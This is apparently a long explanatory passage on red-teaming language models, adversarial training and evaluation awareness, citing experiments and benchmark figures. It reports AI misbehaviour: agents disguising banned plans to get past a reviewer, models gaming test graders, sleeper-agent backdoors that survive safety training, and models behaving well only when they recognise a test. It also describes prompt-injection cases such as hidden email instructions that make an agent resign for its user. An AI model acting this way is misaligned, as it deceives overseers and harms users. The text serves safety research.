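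Such attackers also learn least about the behaviors that the target resists best. Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each forbidden behavior, and training compared each attack's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 fail, every attack earns the average reward and the attacker learns nothing from them.

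### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues changed the reward so that repetition would pay less. Slightly simplified, they trained the attacker to maximize the average of

*R*(*y*) + *λN*(*x*) − *βD*(*x*),

where *x* is the attacker's input and *y* is the target's reply.

*R*(*y*) is the judge's score, such as the estimated probability that the reply is toxic. *N*(*x*) is the novelty bonus, which is higher when *x* is less like the attacker's earlier inputs. Hong and colleagues measured resemblance both by shared sequences of words and by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that rewording an old attack gets only a small bonus.

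*D*(*x*), the penalty for unnatural text, is log(*π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*)), where *π*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes *x* and *π*₀(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary language model does. Without this penalty, the attacker can end up writing gibberish that no user would type. The weights *λ* and *β* set how much novelty and naturalness count. The full version also has a bonus for randomness in the attacker's output.

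Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty, a new one scores 0.6 and 0.8, and both are equally natural. Without a novelty bonus, the familiar attack wins. With the novelty weight *λ* at 0.5, the totals are 0.95 and 1.0, so the new attack wins. But its novelty score falls each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has to look for a different attack.

If the reward terms are added together, an attack that fails completely can still earn a good reward just for being new. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) multiplied the terms instead, so a score near zero on any important term makes the total low. They also penalized long attacks, because their attacker had learned to make its attacks look original by padding them with arbitrary text.

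To vary the subject of the attacks, they had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. To vary the method, they let the attacker make several attempts in a row at the same goal and rewarded each attempt for differing from the earlier ones. One version rewarded only differences in style, not topic. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model.

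| How the attacker was prepared | Variety of attacks (higher is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success alone | 0.02 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 69% |
| Assigned goals, one attempt at a time | 0.11 | 89% |
| Assigned goals, several different attempts | 0.15 | 86% |
| Assigned goals, attempts in different styles | 0.14 | 79% |

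The newer methods worked less well than these numbers suggest. The success rates come from a general content filter. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the assigned goal, the attackers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. These attackers had mostly learned to provoke any reply that the filter would flag. The variety scores are also misleading, because the attacks produced by the novelty reward looked much alike to human readers.

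*Quality-diversity search* prevents repetition by a different rule. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. The method picks an attack from the grid, alters it, and stores the result in the matching cell if it beats the attack already there. Even a very successful attack can replace only attacks in its own cell, so it can't fill the grid.

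But somebody has to choose the grid's categories, and developers often can't predict how a model will fail. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) addresses this problem by using the target's internal activity to pick a varied sample of its outputs. A supervisor run by the developer can do this more easily than an outside attacker, who usually can't see that activity.

A novelty reward can also backfire. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), it slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack and raised it on unfamiliar ones, a good trade for a developer worried about unexpected attacks. But when the researchers added the same reward to their best setup, which used a different target, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding, for reasons they couldn't explain.

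### When the input is a whole situation

An agent gives an attacker far more inputs to manipulate than a chatbot does. Besides messages, its input includes the files it opens, the tools it can use and whatever other people have written in the accounts it can reach. For example, the attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that the agent will read while working for somebody else, which is called *indirect prompt injection*. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers to do this too, and the best ones succeeded 42% of the time.

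An agent can also do harm without a malicious instruction. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 online services, including email, calendars, payments and shared documents, with 914 tools. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a harmless user request and sets the initial state of the services so that carrying out the request could go wrong. The target has access to the request and the services but is not told which harm the scenario is meant to produce.

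In one scenario, the user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent looks up payments, orders and support tickets, all of which it has permission to view. It then posts the customer's personal details to a channel that the company shares with an outside debt collector.

There are far too many possible sequences of tools to try them all, and if the attacker proposes sequences without a system, it tends to choose familiar ones. So it first records what each tool needs and what it changes, then links two tools whenever the first can supply something the second needs. For instance, a tool that creates a document is linked to one that shares it. The resulting network has 29,367 links. The attacker starts from a tool that could cause a particular harm and follows random links backward to find a sequence that leads to it. After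 a success, it replaces tools that weren't essential to see whether the same weakness appears elsewhere. If the agent gets stuck, the attacker works out what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps.

In tests of 250 scenarios per target, this caused harm 7.6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. The average was 19.2%, compared with 10.5% for an earlier method that strings together individually harmless tool calls. The new method also got the agents to use three times as many different tools.

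The percentages don't show how often models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the attacker designed every situation to go wrong. A language model also wrote the simulated services' responses, and real services might behave differently. In nearly all the harmful cases, the harm came only after further messages from the simulated user, so a test that stops after the first request would probably miss most of them.

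### Weaker attackers and human attackers

A supervisor will often be weaker than the model it tests, but there is some evidence that a weaker attacker can succeed. The attacker models built by Beutel and colleagues regularly succeeded against a stronger model. Hong and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and one of their targets was about fifty times as large. An attacker needs only one success, and it can learn from its failures. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without the usual safety training, because a model with that training may refuse to write attacks.

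A weaker attacker model costs less to run, so it can make more attempts for the same money. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared attacks written by Claude 3.5 Haiku with attacks by the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. In one case, Sonnet did better when both made the same number of attempts, but Haiku did better when it made ten times as many. Forecasts from a small sample were right about which model was better 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference.

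All of these targets failed by producing text that a weaker model could write a prompt for and a simple judge could recognize. Those failures are only weak evidence about a target with hidden misbehavior. For example, a model might misbehave only after it sees a correct proof of a theorem that its supervisor can't prove. The supervisor would probably never write that proof, however many attempts it made.

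Comparisons with human attackers give mixed results. Perez and colleagues compared their attackers with paid people who had written 2,598 opening questions for another project. One trained attacker matched the people in both success and variety, but it asked different kinds of questions. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive themselves, against at most 19% of the trained attackers' questions, so each side was probably finding failures that the other missed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attacks had higher success rates than people on most of a set of hacking-style challenges, especially where the work was systematic. People sometimes did better where a challenge needed a new idea.

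*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why success rates per attempt can mislead when comparing human and automated attackers. Open competitions attract many beginners, whose failed attempts lower the human average. Automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts, which can make them look worse than they are. It would be fairer to give both sides the same budget and count the distinct weaknesses each one finds.

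People and AI systems can also work together. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But some let the AI's suggestions narrow what they tried next.

### How rare a failure can tests rule out?

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* random requests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than *p*, a developer needs enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

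(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 test requests without a failure. If one request fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. A thousand tests without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day.

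The tests also need a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would raise about 300 false alarms in those 300,000 tests. If a judge misses half of the real failures, the developer needs twice as many clean tests to reach the same conclusion.

A trained attacker avoids this problem by searching where failures are most likely. But its results don't show how often users will run into those failures, some of which may be so rare that no user ever will.

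Jones and colleagues tried to estimate the frequency of bad behavior by extrapolating from small samples of queries. Because a model's replies vary, a query that fails to produce the behavior once may still produce it on the thousandth try. So they measured each query's probability of producing it, even when that probability was tiny, and tracked how the highest probability rose as the sample grew. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

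Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the worst query in a typical hundred succeeds once in 22,000 tries, and the worst in a thousand once in 3,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 10 and 8, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the figure by 0.8. Two more tenfold increases give 6.4 and 5.1. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore succeed about once in 170 tries, although the developer has tested only a thousand.

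In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses 30% of a set of reworded queries to predict the risk from the rest.

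These forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. That may hold for ordinary customers, but attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. The forecasts also depend on only the ten worst queries in the sample, so a few unlucky draws can make them inaccurate.

As with software flaws, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a search that finds something. The model might be safe, or the attacker might have been too weak, looked in the wrong place or kept trying variations of one idea. The model may also have behaved well because it recognized the test. The rule of 300,000 clean tests doesn't apply here, because the attacker's attempts are neither random nor independent.

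A failed search should be more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a real flaw. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw. If the search would find the flaw 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 9%. If it would find the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of the results above are *attack success rates*. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines this rate as the share of inputs that get past the model's safeguards. In practice, it is usually the share that the judge labels as having got past them.

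Simple judges misclassify some replies. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as useful instructions if it contained a certain keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also count. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and suggest using an unreliable one only to pick out candidates for people to check. A developer can lower the judge's threshold to miss fewer real failures, but this produces more false alarms.

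Training an attacker makes these mistakes more common, because the attacker is rewarded whenever the judge reports a success, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge reliably mistakes some harmless kind of reply for misbehavior, the attacker will learn to elicit more of it. Beutel and colleagues point out that this is reward hacking. They used the same content filter to train their jailbreaking attackers and to measure the results, so the 96% success rate in the table may include some of the filter's errors. A second judge not used in training would give a more trustworthy number.

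Even strong judges disagree a lot. Jung and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol examine the same transcripts. When the target was GPT-5.6 Sol, one judge found harm in 46.0% of scenarios and the other in 23.6%. At least one judge found harm in 50.0%, and both did in 19.6%. Jung and colleagues reported the 19.6% figure. Requiring both judges to agree excludes many false successes but probably also some real ones. They also read all 192 transcripts that both judges called harmful and found no sign that the attacker had exploited the judges. They did not measure how many harmful cases the judges missed.

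To find out how accurate a judge is, people have to label some replies themselves, including some that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 10,000 replies, an attack success rate of 8%. People check 200 of the flagged replies and find 150 harmful ones, which suggests 600 real successes among the 800. They also check 200 of the 9,200 replies the judge passed and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests another 92. The true success rate is then about 6.9%, and the judge caught about 87% of the real successes.

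The second estimate is very uncertain, since 2 in 200 is compatible with about 10 to 330 missed successes. Narrowing that range takes many more labels, nearly all of them on harmless replies. The labeled examples also have to come from the attacker in use, because a judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary conversations may make many more on attacks that training selected for their high scores.

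Human labels are independent evidence only if the labelers make up their own minds. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI system marked possible failures before people gave their verdicts, and people often accepted its assessments with little change. Labelers measuring a judge's errors should therefore not see its verdict first.

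## Training a model on those inputs

Once an attacker has found inputs that make a model misbehave, developers can train the model to respond to them properly, which is called *adversarial training*. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool, and AI companies now use it on agents that read web pages and email.

### A game between attacker and model

Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters and *L*(*θ*, *x*) for its *loss* on an input *x*, a number that is higher the worse the model behaves. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over typical inputs. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst input in *X*, the set of inputs open to the attacker:

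min over *θ* of [ max over *x* in *X* of *L*(*θ*, *x*) ].

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of one round. The attacker puts an email in a user's inbox that contains hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf. The loss on this case is high, so the developer trains the model on it until the model writes the out-of-office reply and ignores the hidden instructions. The attacker then starts again on the updated model.

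Suppose the model's losses on three kinds of attack are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The attacker picks the first. Training cuts that loss to 0.2 but raises the second to 0.5. The worst loss has still fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, and the attacker uses the second attack in the next round. If training against the second attack makes the first effective again, the attacker can keep switching between the two, which is a good reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

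Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that the model would reply safely to every prompt, including prompts nobody tried, if the game reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their version of the game, unsafe replies score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The model can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt got a score below zero, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

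This guarantee holds only if the judge correctly identifies unsafe replies and the attacker can switch to any prompt. In practice, training stops when a particular attacker stops finding failures, and that attacker may be unable to write the prompts that would expose the rest. The argument also uses average scores, so when a model's replies to a prompt vary, good ones could make up for an occasional terrible one.

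### Christiano's red teams and Redwood's injury experiment

Paul Christiano proposed adversarial training as a safety method in a 2016 essay on red teams. A system that performs well on average can still fail disastrously in a rare situation that never came up in training. A red team would look for such situations so that developers could train the system on them before one arose in real use.

Christiano also suggested the project that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. At Redwood Research, they built a system to read three sentences of a story and add a fourth in which no character was injured. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to involve an injury. The team treated any injury that got past the classifier as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

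The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to detect. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce about 12,500 more training examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but this didn't work.

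With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures were also milder. The original classifier had missed a character losing his only hand. In one of the worst examples to fool the final classifier, a character arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which only implies that he had died.

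But a doubling isn't much for a method meant to rule out catastrophes. People could still break the final classifier in under half an hour, and that time would have to double another eleven times to reach nearly 900 hours. Redwood's own researchers also used the tool to construct injuries that were more blatant than the contractors'. The improvement didn't show up in ordinary testing, where the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in randomly sampled stories.

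### Hardening agents against hidden instructions

Redwood couldn't get an automated attacker to work, but by late 2025 OpenAI was routinely using one to defend Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before choosing an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. Some of its attacks got the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps.

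When this attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind prepared training data for Gemini 2.5. The team wrote varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to private information. The team then used automated attacks to add thousands of injections that worked. To get an example of the right response to each one, they ran the model again with a warning in its prompt and kept the replies that did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned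 Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

A set of 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then let the attackers write new injections for Gemini 2.5. These tried to make the agent leak a passport number through either an email tool, which had appeared in the training data, or a calendar tool, which had not.

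| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. The training worked best against beam search, which adds random-looking text to the injection. It helped much less against TAP and actor-critic, which write in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers suspect that this greater capability made the model easier to attack in ordinary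 language.

A simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than the training. It cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report much better protection against new attacks. They identified two faults in Meta-SecAlign, which they consider the best earlier defense. Its developers trained it only on weak, fixed attacks. To keep the model useful, their training method also discouraged it from straying too far from the original model's behavior, but it did so on inputs that contained injections, where the original model behaves badly.

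SecPO, the new method, compares the model with a better example. Ideally, a model should treat an email containing an injection exactly as the original model treats the same email without it:

*π*ideal(reply | email with injection) = *π*original(reply | clean email).

No ideal model exists, but the right-hand side is easy to compute because the developers added the injections themselves and still have the clean emails. They also trained on stronger attacks, using the best of 240 attempts.

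They then tested a model with 27 billion parameters using attack methods not used in its training. With 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate among three attack methods was 13.3%, down from 94.0%, and the model did about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary ability. These are the best results here against new attackers. But Meta-SecAlign's developers had also reported single-digit success rates against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke it more than 95% of the time. The main tests of SecPO also assumed that attackers couldn't see the model's parameters.

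### Training both sides at once

In all these examples, developers concentrated on improving the defending model, but in *self-play* they train the attacker and defender together. Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning. Half the original requests are harmless. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

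Self-play kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. The self-play defender also improved more than one trained on a fixed set of attacks.

Self-play helped more against some outside attack methods than others. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, only from 76% to 66%. Each side sent only one message in the self-play game, which may be why the training helped less with longer conversations.

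*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends self-play to agents. The attacker invents the user's request, the tools and what the tools return, and its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. The defender's reward depends on both safety and usefulness, so the attacker could presumably also earn a high reward by inventing tasks that are impossible but not dangerous.

### Automated researchers against ten failures

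Developers still have to choose a training method and prepare the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), prompt injection, deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

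Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could write any training program and make their own data, usually from the outputs of the model they were trying to fix. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any data from the tests. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code before each run.

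The agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the score before training and *s* the score after. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

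To check whether the improvement was real, the researchers tested it on a benchmark the agents never saw, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool in which one model acts out a scenario to test another. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and was safer in nearly all the Petri tests. But the failures didn't disappear. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

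The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison heavily favors the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it. On three failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

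A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised banned plans to get past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, although agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have got further.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% on alignment tests, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used Petri tests to guide its search, so the result shows that it could improve performance on those tests, but is weaker evidence about anything else.

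Training a model on adversarial inputs depends on having a good test for each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such test, so AI systems could produce convincing work containing errors that neither they nor people notice. Even where good tests exist, a model might pass them because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Behaving well only in tests

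If all the adversarial inputs look like tests, a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when an input looks like a test will have the same loss on them. Training on these inputs therefore doesn't favor the first model over the second. It may even reinforce *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. It recognizes 95% of tests, but also takes 10% of real requests to be tests. Developers will see it misbehave in 1% of tests, but it will misbehave on 18% of real requests. If it misbehaved 20% of the time everywhere before training, the training will seem to have almost solved the problem while making very little difference to users.

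The best-known demonstration that adversarial training can hide an existing behavior is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They deliberately trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the input and then to do something harmful. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behavior survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the adversarial inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger. The experiment didn't measure how often ordinary training would create such a behavior.

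In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research published a related result on training models not to take covert actions against their developers' wishes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the training reduced covert behavior but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the models' written reasoning changed how often they acted covertly.

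### How often models notice, and whether it matters

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure evaluation awareness. Testers can count how often a model mentions on its own that it may be in a test, or they can ask it to tell tests from real use. Counting mentions misses models that notice but don't say so, while asking can overstate the problem, because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise.

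Counting how often models voice suspicion that they are being tested gives much lower numbers than asking them to compare a test transcript with a real one. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Petri tests in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time. But when researchers showed models a Petri transcript next to a real one, the models judged the Petri transcript less realistic 95% of the time.

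Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on a network's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary conversations in six open models. Given a random conversation and a random test question, the probe at each model's best layer rated the conversation as more like real use over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe barely predicted which answers did show one. Test questions differ from everyday chat in many ways, so the probe may partly detect an exam-like style. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the internal distinction existed before fine-tuning and became clearer after it.

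Evidence on whether this awareness changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and 39% of the time when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated test, then guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

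*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarizes studies that disagree about how evaluation awareness affects models' behavior. In one, models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. In another, adding or removing such statements had little or no effect on open models' answers. Changing awareness by altering models' internal states shifted safety-related behavior in different directions in different models. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, but developers can't assume that it is harmless. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

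### More realistic inputs

One response is to make the inputs harder to recognize. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two methods. In *critique refinement*, the model running the test drafts its next move, and a copy of the model under test explains what would make it more realistic. The first model revises the draft, and the copy picks the most realistic version. In the full procedure, the models critique and revise each of four drafts twice at every turn. The second method, *DISH*, tests coding agents inside software that real users run, such as Claude Code, so that the agent's instructions and tools look the same as in real use.

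The measure of success was how often a model judged a test transcript more realistic than a real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do this 50% of the time. Critique refinement raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. DISH raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but left the other models at 3% or below. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but the strongest models could still usually spot the test.

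More realistic tests also found different problems. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but complied with similar ones when they came up gradually in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. A developer who trained only on openly harmful requests would have missed this. However, the more realistic tests drifted from their intended subjects, especially for GPT-5.5. Longer tests that used a similar amount of computing power found more bad behavior overall, though in less realistic situations.

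Some tests may never look real. The UK institute's case study points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers don't yet give to AI, so a well-informed model would have good reason to suspect a test of such a task, however convincing the details. The method also relies on the model under test to identify what looks fake, and a model could withhold some of the signs in order to recognize future tests.

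### Changing internal states

Another response is to stop requiring the attacker to find a real input. Christiano described a version of this in a 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees, and it became known as *relaxed adversarial training*. The attacker only has to describe a kind of situation, such as "the model has just seen a correct proof of this theorem", and doesn't need to be able to write the proof. The overseers try to judge what the model would do if the description were true, and train it to avoid behavior they consider unacceptable. But working out how the model would behave on an input that nobody can give it requires a much better understanding of its internal workings than developers have.

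*Latent adversarial training* is a more practical version. As a model processes an input *x*, each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), that represents what it has worked out so far. The attacker adds a small change *δ* to these numbers, and the training objective becomes

min over *θ* of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *h*(*x*) + *δ*) ],

where *ε* limits the size of the change. Searching for words is slow because text changes in separate steps, but internal states vary smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which direction increases the loss. If a hidden trigger works by putting the network into a certain state, the attacker may be able to produce that state without ever finding the trigger. In the same way, it might produce the state that a model is in when it believes it is working for a real user. A targeted version, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation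 of Refusal* (2025), looks for changes that cause a particular harmful behavior.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that latent adversarial training can make image and language models more robust to hidden triggers and new kinds of attack, without any examples of the inputs that cause the failures. It also gives cases where methods meant to increase robustness made models more vulnerable to failures nobody had trained against.

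The method can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a comparison with their own self-play method, Liu and colleagues found that a form of latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers but reduced the share of harmless requests that a Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. For a Qwen model, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. These requests resembled harmful ones, so the models would probably refuse fewer everyday requests. A likely cause is that some changes put the network into states that no real input would produce, and the model learns to refuse in those states. Making *ε* smaller should reduce this problem, but the changes may then be too small to imitate a hidden trigger.

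Testers can also change a model's internal states without further training. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code in tests but not in real use. Shifting its internal states toward those associated with real use made it add fewer hints, so the shift at least partly overcame its recognition of the test. The researchers could check this because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests. If a model learned to recognize tests on its own, developers wouldn't know which behavior should change. If they saw no change, they might not be able to tell whether the shift had failed or the model already behaved the same way in tests and real use.

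## Identifying training processes that teach bad behaviour

Adversarial training tries to correct bad behavior after a model has learned it. A supervisor can also look for parts of training that would teach such behavior. In reinforcement learning, the main thing to inspect is the *environment*, which consists of a task, the files and tools the model gets, and the grader that scores its work.

### What makes training dangerous

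The most familiar danger is a grader that accepts wrong work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found examples of this in data that developers had used to train a coding model. One patch contained a table of the tests' expected answers and code to recognize the random numbers the tests used. Another removed two security checks from a login service. Both patches passed the tests, so they went into the training data as examples of good work.

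Other tasks have no honest solution. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems, in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. If honest work never earns a reward on a task, only tricks can. In that case the first section's rule, *d* > 1 − *h*, can't be satisfied, because even a monitor that caught every trick would only make cheating earn as little reward as honest work.

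Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and that text can carry unwanted traits. A penalty meant to stop misbehavior can also teach a model to hide it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

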